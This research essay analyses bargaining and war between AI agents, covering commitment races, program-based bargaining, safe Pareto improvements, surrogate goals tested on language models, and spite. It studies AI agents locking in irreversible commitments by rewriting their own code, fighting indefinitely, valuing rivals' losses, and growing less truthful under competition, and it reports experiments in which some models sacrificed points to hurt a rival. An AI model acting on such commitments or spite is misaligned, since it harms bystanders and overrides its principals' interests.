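France is one of Slantchev's cases. In 1916 it held the fortress of Verdun against Germany, with about 400,000 casualties. In 1940 it gave up Paris after about 90,000 dead and 250,000 wounded, because the German attack had wrecked the high command's ability to organize resistance. France still had a little leverage because its government could have continued the war from Algiers, and in return for its surrender, Germany promised not to use the French fleet.

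In the summer of 1945 Japan still had more than two million men under arms. Its military leaders did not expect to win, but they hoped to inflict such heavy losses on an invasion that the United States would offer better terms. In Slantchev's account, they gave up that hope when Soviet forces quickly defeated the Japanese army in Manchuria. North Vietnam, by contrast, never lost its power to hurt. Ho Chi Minh had told the French that he would win even if they killed ten of his men for each one they lost.

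These cases make the mechanism plausible, but they don't test the model, and Slantchev presents them only as illustrations. Japan's leaders had misjudged how much damage they could do, but the model assumes that nobody misjudges anything. Slantchev acknowledges that the model cannot explain why Japan changed its mind.

Two agents that could always rebuild would never lose the power to hurt each other, so their wars could not end as those of France and Japan did. They would still have another reason to settle. In the 50-period war, both agents can do as much damage on the last day as on the first, but they stop because neither would accept a longer war when it could give in instead.

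Rapid recovery also makes an agent harder to hurt. American bombing did little to coerce North Vietnam, partly because the country's economy was agricultural and its simple infrastructure was easy to repair. Similarly, an agent that restored its copies and computers within days would secure more for itself under attack than one that recovered slowly, which would narrow the range of settlements and shorten the longest possible war.

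A fights because it expects B to exploit any offer to stop, and B fights because it expects the same of A. Those expectations are the only causes of the war, so if a war can end only when its causes do, as Slantchev and Leventoğlu hold, this one can end only when the expectations change. Agents that recognized this would have a reason to change them.

### Why would anyone choose this equilibrium?

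Powell reports Fearon's suggestion that some wars may be coordination failures, like the stag hunt. In that game, two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. If each expects the other to chase hares, both do, although both would prefer the stag. Powell names Slantchev's model as a richer example and judges that such models explain war only weakly. Their main weakness is that, if both sides would be better off in a peaceful equilibrium, a theory of war has to explain why they ended up in one where they fight.

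Chun and colleagues similarly object that the strike model allows so many patterns of striking that it predicts almost nothing, and that its strategies are so elaborate that they are hard to find in real life. Software agents could easily follow elaborate strategies, so the objection about realism is weaker for them, but the objection about prediction applies to them as much as to unions.

Chun and colleagues also describe a model in which a strike does not depend on such a choice. A union and a firm pay in every period to prepare for their next dispute, and the union dissolves if it loses a strike. A strike can therefore end these payments, much as a war can end the cost of deterrence. Suppose the preparations cost 10 a period in total, each side has an even chance of winning, and each period counts 0.95 times as much as the one before. The two sides will strike unless a strike costs them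 95 or more in total. They need no special expectations about each other, because no peaceful division would satisfy both. Making both sides indestructible would weaken this explanation, as it would the one based on deterrence, but not Slantchev's.

Slantchev partly explains why states would form such expectations. In real wars, each side is unsure how determined the other is, and may fear that an offer to stop will look like weakness and invite larger demands. Public opinion could have the same effect. During the Vietnam War, neither the Johnson administration nor North Vietnam seriously tried to start negotiations, because each thought that stopping early would give the other an advantage. But this explanation depends on private information, which the model was designed to exclude. Agents that could prove their strength and resolve to each other would not have this reason to read an offer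 as weakness.

Fully informed agents could still pick up such expectations from their training or from past disputes. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, no language model ever chose a concession, even when it was losing. If two agents both treated every offer to stop as a surrender, they would be in the same position as A and B on the first day of the war.

### Talking and changing plans together

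Talking beforehand might not prevent the fighting. Rabin (1994), in *A Model of Pre-Game Communication*, proves that if two fully informed players talk for a long time before they play and then reach an equilibrium, each gets at least what it would get in the efficient equilibrium that is worst for it. In the example, the lopsided settlement that gives A 0.301 is efficient, so talking guarantees A no more than that. The 50-period war gives A 0.3025, so Rabin's result does not rule it out.

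Jamison's *Valuable Cheap Talk and Equilibrium Selection* reaches a more hopeful conclusion. The players can send as many messages as they like, and the messages they find credible shape what they expect of each other. If they also choose their messages well, they end up in an efficient equilibrium. Whether talk prevents the war therefore depends on how agents interpret messages. B would believe an offer of an equal split, but would also believe that A was about to accept less.

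Agents have a stronger remedy if they can agree to drop a plan whenever both would gain. After ten periods of the war, fighting on is worth 0.334 to each agent, while an immediate equal split is worth 0.5, so both would abandon the plan. Since they could foresee this, they would not start the war.

The lopsided settlements are harder to rule out, because B does not want to give up 0.699. But B's threatened attack would also waste resources. If A has just refused an offer and B is about to attack, both do better by keeping the peace for that period and then carrying on as before. If A can count on this, it loses nothing by refusing and has no reason to accept 0.301. The range of settlements then shrinks back to the status quo, and the fear that kept both sides fighting disappears.

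Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025) find a similar effect in a different setting, where an adviser with its own interests repeatedly advises someone who knows less. The person advised can get the best possible payoff in some equilibrium. But if the two can renegotiate, no outcome close to that one survives, while efficient compromises do.

The objection to Slantchev's explanation is therefore strongest for agents that know everything about each other and can revise their plans jointly. Programs that read each other could do this, although a pair of programs that always fight is also stable. The agents would still disagree over whether to allow revision at all, because each wants its opponent to be able to call off an attack but wants to be unable to call off its own. In the example, an agent that always carried out its attacks could get up to 0.699, while one that agreed to skip them would get 0.5.

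## Incompatible commitments

An agent that can bind itself can make its demands believable as well as its promises. If A commits to fighting unless it gets 70 of a stake of 100, B may do better to accept 30 than to fight. But B can make the same commitment. If both do so before either learns what the other has done, their demands add up to 140 and they fight.

### A game of clashing demands

Suppose agents A and B are dividing a stake of 100. Each either binds itself to demand 70 or asks for 50 and stays free to accept less. If both ask for 50, they split the stake evenly. If only one binds itself, the other accepts 30. If both bind themselves, they fight. Each then has an even chance of winning the 100 and loses 40 either way, so a fight is worth 10 to each on average. The table gives A's payoff, then B's.

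| | B asks for 50 | B binds itself to 70 |
|---|---|---|
| A asks for 50 | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| A binds itself to 70 | 70, 30 | 10, 10 |

Let q be the chance that B binds itself. A expects 50(1 − q) + 30q if it asks for 50, and 70(1 − q) + 10q if it binds itself. The two amounts are equal when q is one half. If each agent binds itself half the time, neither can gain by behaving differently. They clash one time in four, and each averages 40 instead of the 50 it would get from an even split.

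The game also has two peaceful equilibria, in which one agent always binds itself and the other always gives way. Each agent prefers the equilibrium in which the other gives way, and the game doesn't determine which one they will play. Game theorists call games with this structure Chicken.

If a fight costs each agent c instead of 40, each binds itself with probability 20/c, and they fight with probability (20/c)². If a fight cost each agent 200, because it might destroy the loser, they would fight only one time in a hundred.

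These figures assume that each agent judges the other correctly. If A thinks B is only 40 percent likely to bind itself, A expects 46 from binding itself and 42 from asking for 50, so it binds itself. If B makes the same estimate of A, it also binds itself, and they are certain to fight.

### From crossed letters to border outposts

*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) quotes Thomas Schelling's example of the danger of incompatible commitments, from *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Two people haggle over the price of a house. Whoever makes a final offer first wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. But if they bargain by letter, each may sign a final offer before the other's arrives, and then "both are bound to incompatible positions."

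Vincent Crawford turned this into a formal theory of disagreement in 1982. In his model, players whose demands clash learn only afterwards how much they would lose by backing down, so making a demand is a gamble. The model usually has several equilibria. In 2008 Ellingsen and Miettinen showed that there is only one if committing to a demand carries a small penalty and attempts to commit sometimes fail. In that equilibrium, both players always try to commit to the largest demand they could win, and if attempts nearly always succeed, they almost never agree.

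Suppose two agents would split 100 equally if neither bound itself, and a fight would cost each of them 10, leaving each with 40. The most A can get B to concede is then 60. If B has not bound itself, A can get 60 instead of 50 by binding itself to that demand. If B has, A ends up with 40 whether it fights or gives way. Any chance that B's attempt to bind itself fails is therefore enough to make A try to bind itself.

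Baliga and Sjöström assume that challenging the other side also harms the challenger, for example through sanctions or lost goodwill, and that only the challenger knows how much. Some sides then hold back, so clashes can be rare even if no one can revoke a challenge. One of their cases is the 1962 border war between China and India. Both countries had been moving forces into remote, mostly unoccupied mountains since the late 1950s, partly for domestic reasons, and could not back down even though neither wanted a war.

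They also find that making conflict more damaging can make it more likely, because a side with more to lose will concede more, which makes challenging it more tempting. This happens in a simplified version of their model. Suppose two agents are dividing 100, each has an even chance of winning a fight, and the amount each gives up to bind itself is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50. If each agent loses c by fighting, a rival will accept as little as 50 − c, so an agent that binds itself alone gains c, before subtracting what it gave up to do so. Each agent then binds itself with probability c/(50 + c), which rises with c. Once c passes 50, a rival would concede everything, so the demand can't grow any further. The probability is then 50/(50 + c), which falls as c rises.

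| Cost of a fight to each agent | Chance of a clash if the only high demand is 70 and binding is free | Largest demand a rival would grant | Chance of a clash if agents make that demand and pay to bind themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | The rival would not grant 70 | 60 | 3% |
| 25 | 64% | 75 | 11% |
| 50 | 16% | 100 | 25% |
| 100 | 4% | 100 | 11% |
| 200 | 1% | 100 | 4% |

In both versions, agents would clash much more often if they no longer feared destruction and so lost 50 in a fight instead of 200. In the second version, the risk of a clash falls again only when fights do so little damage that a threat wins little.

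Protecting only one side has a different effect. Baliga and Sjöström discuss President Reagan's plan for a missile shield, which would have made the United States more willing to challenge the Soviet Union and less willing to give way. In the simplified model, suppose a fight costs A 10 and B 50. A can demand everything, while B can demand at most 60. In equilibrium, A always commits to its demand and B always gives in, so they never fight and B gets nothing.

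### Racing to commit

Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) applies this reasoning to AI. An agent that looks only at the consequences of its choices will threaten others when it expects them to yield, and will yield to threats it believes. An agent that commits first can therefore influence one that commits later, and both have reason to hurry. The order depends on what each agent knows about the other, so an agent that predicts its rival's commitment before making its own counts as second, even if it commits earlier in time.

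Haste matters because an agent that commits early has thought less about what to commit to. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve early to punish bullies, but they define bullying differently. One objects to any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, and the other sets the limit by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into a war.

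Two standard definitions of a fair deal, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, can differ widely. Suppose A and B divide 100 units of computing power and get nothing if they fail to agree. A can use all 100, but B can use only 50. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, which gives 50 to each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, so A gets 67 and B gets 33. If A has committed to punishing anyone who denies it 67, and B to punishing anyone who denies it 50, they fight, even though each is only enforcing a standard definition of fairness.

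One objection is that capable agents would see this coming. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early may lead them to choose before they are as wise as people in every way that matters, and that even wiser agents might make mistakes nobody has foreseen. Another objection is that costly fights are rare among people today. Kokotajlo answers that an AI system could make a drastic commitment by changing its own code, could prove it more easily, and might be harder to retaliate against. The last point applies well to an indestructible agent. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is a big one.

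*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that a superintelligent agent could resist this pressure by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from growing into a disaster.

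### DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) describes how two AI agents might bargain when each can make commitments in stages. The agents act through programs that can take each other into account, as in program equilibrium. The model divides the bargaining into the periods before and after a moment T, when each agent first knows the single program the other has committed to using.

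After T, the programs bargain. Each reports its demand and its fallback plan if they fail to agree, such as leaving the resource alone or fighting for it. If one is committed to demanding 50 percent and the other 70, both carry out their fallback plans. Demands can be conditional. A's program might demand everything if it can prove that B's program would eventually give in, and otherwise accept no less than half.

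Before T, each agent decides what to commit to and when. It can make a partial commitment, which narrows its later choices without fixing them. For example, it might hand its remaining decisions to a successor it has designed, adopt a particular theory of rational choice, or write a norm of treating both sides alike into a specification that others can audit. Partial commitments let an agent influence its rival early and settle the details after it has learned more or become better at binding itself. The agent can also use the time to think, or open and close the channels through which it learns about its rival's commitments.

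An agent can resist pressure by closing a communication channel. Suppose A plans to use a sophisticated program that would insist on an even split, but cannot yet prove that it will. If B commits to demanding 70 before then and A hears of it, A may give way. B gains from committing early only because A will hear, so A can remove B's reason to do so by cutting itself off until its own program is ready and letting B know it has cut itself off. The danger is that B may do the same, and then each commits without knowing what the other has done.

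DiGiovanni rules out two causes of war by assuming that every commitment is fully believable and that the agents have no private information. The model has only two agents, so it leaves out reputation, and it also omits choices by the companies that build the agents. It does not assume that the agents commit at the same moment or reach an equilibrium.

DiGiovanni's follow-up post, *Taboo "equilibrium"*, explains why. In a Nash equilibrium, each side's strategy is the best reply to what the other side actually does, so each must predict the other correctly. Agents that can write conditional programs have an enormous range of strategies to predict, and they also have a reason not to look at the other side's strategy.

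Suppose B could read A's program before choosing its own. A can foresee this and add a clause that demands 70 from any agent that has looked, since such an agent probably plans to adapt to what it reads. In the 50-or-70 game, looking would then get B 30. If B expects A to commit to 70 half the time against an agent that has not looked, choosing without looking gets B 40 on average, so B does not look. DiGiovanni wrote in a 2023 post, *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, that an agent that waits to remove its uncertainty loses its chance to influence the bargain.

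The same difficulty arises if B writes a program that automatically lowers its demand whenever their demands clash, because A can write one that demands more from programs like B's. Two agents that reasoned identically might settle on a fair demand, since each might expect the other to choose as it did. But even agents that share a theory of rational choice may frame the dispute differently or have different evidence. Past behavior is also a poor guide to what the other agent will do, because earlier dealings probably had lower stakes.

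DiGiovanni's argument explains how very capable agents could clash, but not how often they would. The one-in-four figure from the simple game is a benchmark for agents that judge each other correctly.

### Renegotiation clauses

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) proposes that each program include a clause for handling incompatible commitments. Each program checks whether the other has such a clause, then works out what the two would do without the clauses. If the result would be wasteful and both clauses name the same better outcome, the programs choose that outcome. Otherwise, each does what it would have done without the clause.

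In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their employers. One employer values slot 1 at 3 and slot 2 at 1, and the other's values are the reverse. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and failing to meet is worth 0. Each assistant expects the other to yield, so each insists on its employer's favorite slot, and the meeting never happens. With matching clauses, they would fall back on slot 3.

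DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that an agent always does at least as well, by its own estimate, with some renegotiation clause as without one, provided it is sure that nobody will punish it for having the clause. Under similar assumptions, the agent will be willing to renegotiate at least to a floor, which is the least it would get from any deal that wastes nothing. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, describes this floor as each side's least preferred trade.

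The floor in the 50-or-70 game is 30 each, more than the 10 each agent gets from a fight. But the proof takes each agent's expectations about its rival as given, and the clause may change them. If a clash gives each agent 30, an agent loses nothing by committing to 70. It gets 70 instead of 50 if its rival does not commit, and 30 either way if its rival does. Both agents therefore commit every time and get 30 each, whereas they would have averaged 40 without the clause.

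The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni works, recognizes this danger in its *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). It expects agents to accept such arrangements only from rivals whose demands would not rise as a result, and treats the exact form of that condition as an open question.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A renegotiation clause is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves no party worse off, however the bargaining turns out. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the term in 2022. Such a change is useful when two sides can't agree on a fixed settlement because each expects to win. In the 50-or-70 game, an agent confident that its rival will yield expects 70, so it won't accept an even split or a coin toss instead.

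*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) describes two countries disputing a seaway opened by melting ice. Each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. If only one sends its navy, it gets a payoff of 5 and the other gets 0. If both make announcements, they share control and get 2 each, and if both send navies, they fight a costly war. Each country may expect to get 5, but no joint plan gives them more than 7 in total, so no agreement can satisfy both.

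They can, however, agree to make the choice on paper. Each writes down "navy" or "announcement", and they reveal the papers together. They then carry out the joint plan they agreed in advance for that combination. These plans can use options that would be too risky without an agreement, such as letting one country take the whole seaway. The plans turn a payoff of v into 0.6v + 2, so the winner still gets 5, the loser gets 2 instead of 0, and shared control is worth 3.2 instead of 2. Because the new payoffs are an increasing linear function of the old ones, each country has the same reasons as before to choose "navy" or "announcement". Neither does worse with the agreement, whatever they would have done without it.

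The method needs an unused source of value, and the 50-or-70 game has none because every peaceful outcome already shares out the full 100. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, suggest that the agents sell a certificate to an outsider before they bargain. The agents promise that if both bind themselves to 70, they will take the 100 peacefully instead of fighting, keep 10 each, which is what a fight would have left them, and pay the other 80 to the certificate's holder. A buyer who expects a clash one time in four will pay up to 20 for the certificate, which gives each agent up to 10.

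Every payoff in the game is now 10 higher, so each agent has the same reason to bind itself as before. They still clash one time in four, but the clash destroys nothing, and each averages 50 instead of 40. This works only if the agents make no other commitments before the sale, the buyer has no influence on their choices, and the price does not affect what they believe about each other. The buyer would also have to trust two powerful agents to pay after a clash.

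### How often such improvements exist

In the same study, from November 2026, Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how often different methods work. They generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 options, with every payoff drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each game, a computer removed options that no sensible player would choose and then searched for a safe improvement.

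| What the players can agree to do | Games with a safe improvement | Games where only one side can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Give their delegates different goals | 6.4% | 0% |
| Choose on paper and follow a joint plan | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| The same, with the option of destroying their own payoffs | 10.6% | 2.6% |
| The same, with payments between the players | 46.3% | 33.0% |

Payments make the biggest difference, but in 71 percent of the games where they help, only one player can gain. The other is no worse off but has no incentive to sign. Random games are also a poor model of a dispute over a fixed stake. In the study's symmetric version of Chicken, where every outcome except a clash is worth the same in total, payments between the players achieve nothing, and only the outside buyer helps. With an outside buyer, an improvement exists in nearly every game where the players' interests are not directly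 opposed.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an owner gives an agent to draw threats away from what the owner cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

Suppose B threatens to spend 10 on an attack that would do A 50 of damage unless A hands over 30. A's agent gives in 60 percent of the time, and B carries out the threat the other 40 percent. A loses on average

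0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 50 = 38,

and B gains 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 10 = 14.

Now A makes its agent care as much about B burning 10 of B's own money as about the attack. B can threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent still gives in 60 percent of the time. On average, B still gains 14, but A's loss falls from 38 to 18 because a refusal now costs A nothing.

The match has to be close. If the agent gave in to the new threat only 40 percent of the time, B would gain just 6 and would go back to threatening the attack. If the match is perfect, B has no reason to prefer either threat, so A needs to give B a reason to prefer the new one, for example by making its agent slightly less willing to yield to the original. B also has to believe that the agent has the new goal. The Center's agenda also discusses timing. If an agent adopts the surrogate goal before setting its demands, it cares about the threats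 those demands may attract, so it has reason to keep them down. If it sets its demands before adopting the goal, it expects later threats to fall on something it does not care about, so it may demand more.

### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing money from being burned. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4. Each had an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending money on pineapple pizzas. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a directory listing or face damaging rumors. In the burning version, it threatens to burn its own cash instead. The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario to see whether a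 model gave in to the burning threat as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary threat.

They compared four methods:

- The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Another split the work into separate prompts that detected a burning threat, translated it into the ordinary threat, and had the model respond to the translation without seeing the original.
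- A variant of this used a model with extra training in translation.
- The last trained the model directly to respond to both kinds of threat alike.

Direct training matched the original behavior best, the split prompts came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse.

The researchers also checked for side effects, using 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The split prompts changed the models' choices least, by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, because they leave a scenario without a burning threat unchanged. Direct training changed choices by about 9 points. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the models reasoned step by step and by more than 10 when they did not.

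The tests used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are several generations old, and the researchers trained only GPT-3.5. It often refused to translate threats, leaving usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Without special instructions, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to rewrite the prompts before testing. Newer models may follow a simple prompt better. The models could only give in or refuse, and no opponent chose which threat to make, so the study shows that developers can build the behavior but not that a rival would believe in it and switch its threats.

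### Who gets the gains

These remedies make a clash less harmful but don't settle who should get what. An agent that commits to demanding 70 still gets far more than half if its rival gives way, and surrogate goals leave a threatener as likely to get what it demands as before.

The agents also have to divide the savings. The certificate in the 50-or-70 game sold for 20, but the agents need not take 10 each. A and B could each bind themselves to demand 15. In the November study, payments allowed both players to gain in about 13 percent of the random games. In most of those games (8.4 percent of the total), the players preferred different improvements. Giving delegates new goals helped in far fewer games but led to disagreement over which improvement to choose in only 0.2 percent, partly because it left less to redistribute.

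DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem with their floor, which neither agent has to bargain over. They also prove that whenever the agents' interests conflict, some set of beliefs will leave them with no more than the floor, even if their programs can renegotiate repeatedly.

### When neither side can be destroyed

Destroying an agent also ends its commitments. If each year of fighting had a 20 percent chance of eliminating one side, a war between two agents committed to fighting until paid would last five years on average. A war between indestructible agents would not end this way, because every surviving copy would have the same commitment.

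Commitments may lapse. In a 2014 model by Ellingsen and Miettinen, the two sides always agree eventually, but only after one side's commitment has lapsed. If each agent's commitment had a 10 percent chance of lapsing each year, a war would last a little over five years on average. If fighting cost each agent 40 a year, each would lose about 210, more than twice the stake. An AI agent's commitment would never lapse if the agent could write it permanently into its code.

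Indestructible agents do always have someone left to make a deal with. Two agents could write an end date into their rules, so that after a clash they fight for a fixed period and then split evenly. If each agent loses 40 per year of fighting, a one-year limit means that each loses 40 in a clash, as in the original game. They would clash one time in four and lose 20 between them on average. With a five-year limit, each would lose 200 in a clash, but they would clash only one time in a hundred and lose 4 between them on average.

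This seems to favor long fights, but only if the agents judge each other correctly. If both wrongly expect the other to yield, together they lose 80 under the one-year limit and 400 under the five-year limit, and without a limit the loss never stops growing. So DiGiovanni's reasons for doubting that agents would reach an equilibrium are also reasons for agents to limit how long their commitments can make them fight.

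An agent has to set the limit before the war starts. If it could change its rule during the war, its rival could hope to outlast it, and if it couldn't, it would be too late to add an exception. The exception could apply only if the rival has the same one, so that neither agent gives anything up by being the only one to include it.

If the agents' holdings are secure, fighting can damage only things outside their control, so they lose less in each year of conflict. A threat to fight, like any other threat, has no force against a fully invulnerable agent. But an agent that committed itself to attacking before learning that its rival was invulnerable would keep spending resources on attacks that achieve nothing.

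## When conflict costs the agents little or is wanted for itself

Every deal described so far is valuable because it avoids the destruction that fighting would cause. Agents that do not mind this destruction gain nothing from such a deal. An agent that no rival can destroy, and that can replace lost equipment within days, may gain almost nothing.

Clifton and colleagues describe two ways advanced AI systems could end up in a damaging conflict. In the first, all the agents would prefer some other outcome, but hidden information, weak commitments or clashing demands keep them from reaching it. In the second, no such outcome exists, because fighting is not costly to at least one of them. Better ways of making promises and revealing information can help only in the first case. A war of the second kind is not inefficient in Fearon's sense, though it may be a disaster for everyone else.

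Clifton and colleagues think fighting is unlikely to cost an agent nothing at all. They treat that as the extreme case, and point out that the less an agent minds fighting, the fewer deals both sides prefer to war. An agent may mind fighting less because the damage falls on others, because it values its rival's losses, or because one part of it chooses war while another part bears the costs.

### Damage that falls on other people

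Suppose A and B dispute a stake of 100, A would win 60 percent of the time, and each agent would lose 1 by fighting. The fight would also wreck homes and power lines worth 40 to the people living nearby. It would destroy 42 in all, but the agents count only their own 2, so the bargaining range for A's share runs from 59 to 61.

Two agents with secure holdings could easily have little to lose by fighting each other. If neither cares about anything outside its holdings, they lose little more than effort in a fight over an unclaimed site.

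The people's losses affect the bargaining if the agents care about them. If each agent weighed those losses a quarter as heavily as its own, it would lose 1 + 0.25 × 40 = 11 points in a fight, and the bargaining range would widen from 2 points to 22. But a rival could then threaten the people to extract concessions from an agent that cares about them.

Competition can harm outsiders even when the competitors never attack each other. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) finds that language models competing for customers, votes or attention become less truthful and less safe as they become more successful, which harms their audiences.

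### Valuing the other side's loss

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if it wants, at least under some conditions, to frustrate other agents' preferences as an end in itself. It might want to harm others in general, members of a particular group, or only those it thinks have wronged it. An agent that punishes cheaters purely to deter cheating is not spiteful.

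Suppose A values each unit that B loses at 0.5, and a fight would cost A 5 and B 10. A's net cost is

5 − 0.5 × 10 = 0.

Spite also affects which deals A will accept, because A dislikes whatever B receives. With 60 percent odds, war leaves A with 55 on average and B with 30, an outcome A values at 55 − 0.5 × 30 = 40. A division that gives A a share x is worth x − 0.5(100 − x) to A, so A needs at least 60. Without spite, A would accept 55. B will let A have up to 70, so A's spite shrinks the range of deals both will accept from 15 points to 10. If B is equally spiteful, it will let A have at most 65, and the range shrinks to 5.

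This calculation extends to any costs and any degree of spite. If A and B weigh each other's losses at sA and sB, the width of the range is

(cA + cB)(1 − sA × sB) / ((1 + sA)(1 + sB)).

The bargaining range vanishes when sA × sB reaches 1, so two agents that each value the other's loss as much as their own gain cannot settle, however much they would lose by fighting. If only one agent is spiteful, a deal remains as long as the stake is large enough to cover it. Making the agents safer does not change this threshold, but it lowers cA and cB, which narrows any remaining range.

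A spiteful agent would get no satisfaction from attacking a rival that can't be harmed at all. A rival that can be harmed but not destroyed, however, can suffer losses indefinitely. Suppose A values each unit B loses at half a unit of its own. If A gives up 4 units a year to make B lose 10, A comes out ahead by 1 unit each year, and these gains can continue because B is never destroyed.

Clifton and colleagues also describe unforgiving agents, which would rather punish a rival indefinitely than accept any settlement but the one they prefer. Two such agents that prefer different settlements would behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, though neither chose to commit.

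### How training could produce spite

Training that ranks agents against each other can reward spite. Suppose A has 50 points and B has 52, and A can give up 5 points to make B lose 10. If it does, A leads 45 to 42. If developers keep whichever agent scores highest, they select for agents willing to make that sacrifice. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns of this pressure, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* raises it for research tournaments, where organizers have to decide how to reward competing programs.

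Macé and colleagues describe other ways an AI agent could become spiteful. Spite may help an agent because rivals give way to an opponent they expect to accept heavy losses. An agent trained to imitate people may copy their habit of retaliating even when it does them no good. Human negotiators also often overestimate how much their interests conflict, and an agent learning from their behavior could wrongly conclude that they want the other side to lose.

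Excessive punishment may also survive training because agents never carry it out. If every agent threatens to punish a single betrayal forever, nobody betrays anyone, so training never penalizes the harshness of the punishment.

Macé and colleagues suggest scoring agents on their own results instead of their rank, replacing some games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and filtering out examples of human spite. They are not confident that such changes would last in a system whose goals had otherwise gone wrong. They also warn that an agent known to be less spiteful might get worse deals, but they expect this effect to be small because rivals may not know what shaped the agent's preferences or may have already fixed their demands.

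### When those who choose war do not pay for it

Jackson and Morelli's *Political Bias and War* drops Fearon's assumption that each side is a single actor. It defines a leader's political bias as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk. A leader who would receive 30 percent of the gains and owns 10 percent of the wealth at risk has a bias of 3. A leader who would lose office after a defeat may have a bias below 1.

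In one example, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each country 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser, so each country expects to gain 20 and lose 30. Each leader multiplies the expected gain by a number, the leader's bias, and wants war if the bias is above 1.5.

An unbiased rival would pay up to 10 to avoid the war. A leader with a bias of 3 is just willing to accept that, because war is worth 3 × 20 − 30 = 30 to that leader, and so is a payment of 10, which also counts three times. If both leaders have a bias of 3, both want war and no payment can prevent it. Two unbiased leaders never fight if their countries can pay each other and keep their promises.

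The first row below is Jackson and Morelli's example. The others repeat the calculation for cheaper wars.

| Cost of war to each country | Leader wants war if bias is above | Largest bias an unbiased rival can buy off |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.22 |

When war costs 10, a leader with a bias of 1.3 keeps the peace without any payment. When it costs 2, the same leader goes to war no matter what an unbiased rival is willing to offer. If indestructibility lowers the cost of fighting, much smaller biases can lead to war.

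A country may want a biased leader. In the example, choosing a leader with a bias of 3 gains it 10 if the other country's leader is unbiased. If both countries choose such leaders, they fight and each loses 10 on average. Jackson and Morelli show that whenever countries choose their leaders' biases and still avoid war, at least one leader is biased towards war. Uncertainty about the spoils can also lead to war. A leader with a bias of 3 will fight if the spoils turn out to be 60 instead of 40, and a country may accept that risk if 40 is likely enough.

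People who delegate to AI agents could create the same bias. If a company credited its agent with everything the agent captured but counted only a third of the company's losses against it, the agent would have a bias of 3. The company might do this deliberately to win concessions. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a survey, reports evidence that delegating to an autonomous agent can work as a commitment, since people cannot change course mid-game. It also cites findings that delegation can lead to more selfish behavior and cheating.

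Fear of removal restrains some human leaders, but a rival cannot remove an indestructible agent. Its owner could still replace it for starting a fight and losing it. An agent's copies could also be divided if some plan attacks from protected machines while others lose their computers. Copies that share a goal would count each other's losses, so this would matter only if their goals had drifted apart.

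### What experiments on language models find

Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, tested whether language models would give up points to hold a rival back. Eight models chose among options that gave points to themselves and to another model. The table shows one version of the game. The last column shows how much weight a spiteful player would have to put on the rival's loss for that option to be the player's best choice.

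| Option | Own points | Rival's points | Weight on the rival's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | Below 0.17 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.17 to 0.67 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 0.67 to 0.75 |
| D | −1 | −6 | Above 0.75 |

In this version, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick moved towards options that penalized the rival heavily, even when it lost points itself. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B, which gives up one point to make the rival lose six, although they gave ethical reasons for their choices. A Mistral model cooperated throughout.

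These choices may not reflect a lasting preference. The prompt presented the game as an evaluation and showed each model whether it was ahead or behind, so a model could reasonably have treated winning as its task. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

Revenge seems to vary as much between models. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) gave six models positions from the board game Ludo, with and without a note that an opponent had recently captured one of their pieces. The boards were identical, so the note should not have mattered. Qwen-Plus changed its move 33 percent of the time and DeepSeek-Chat 20 percent, while the other four changed theirs at most 6 percent.

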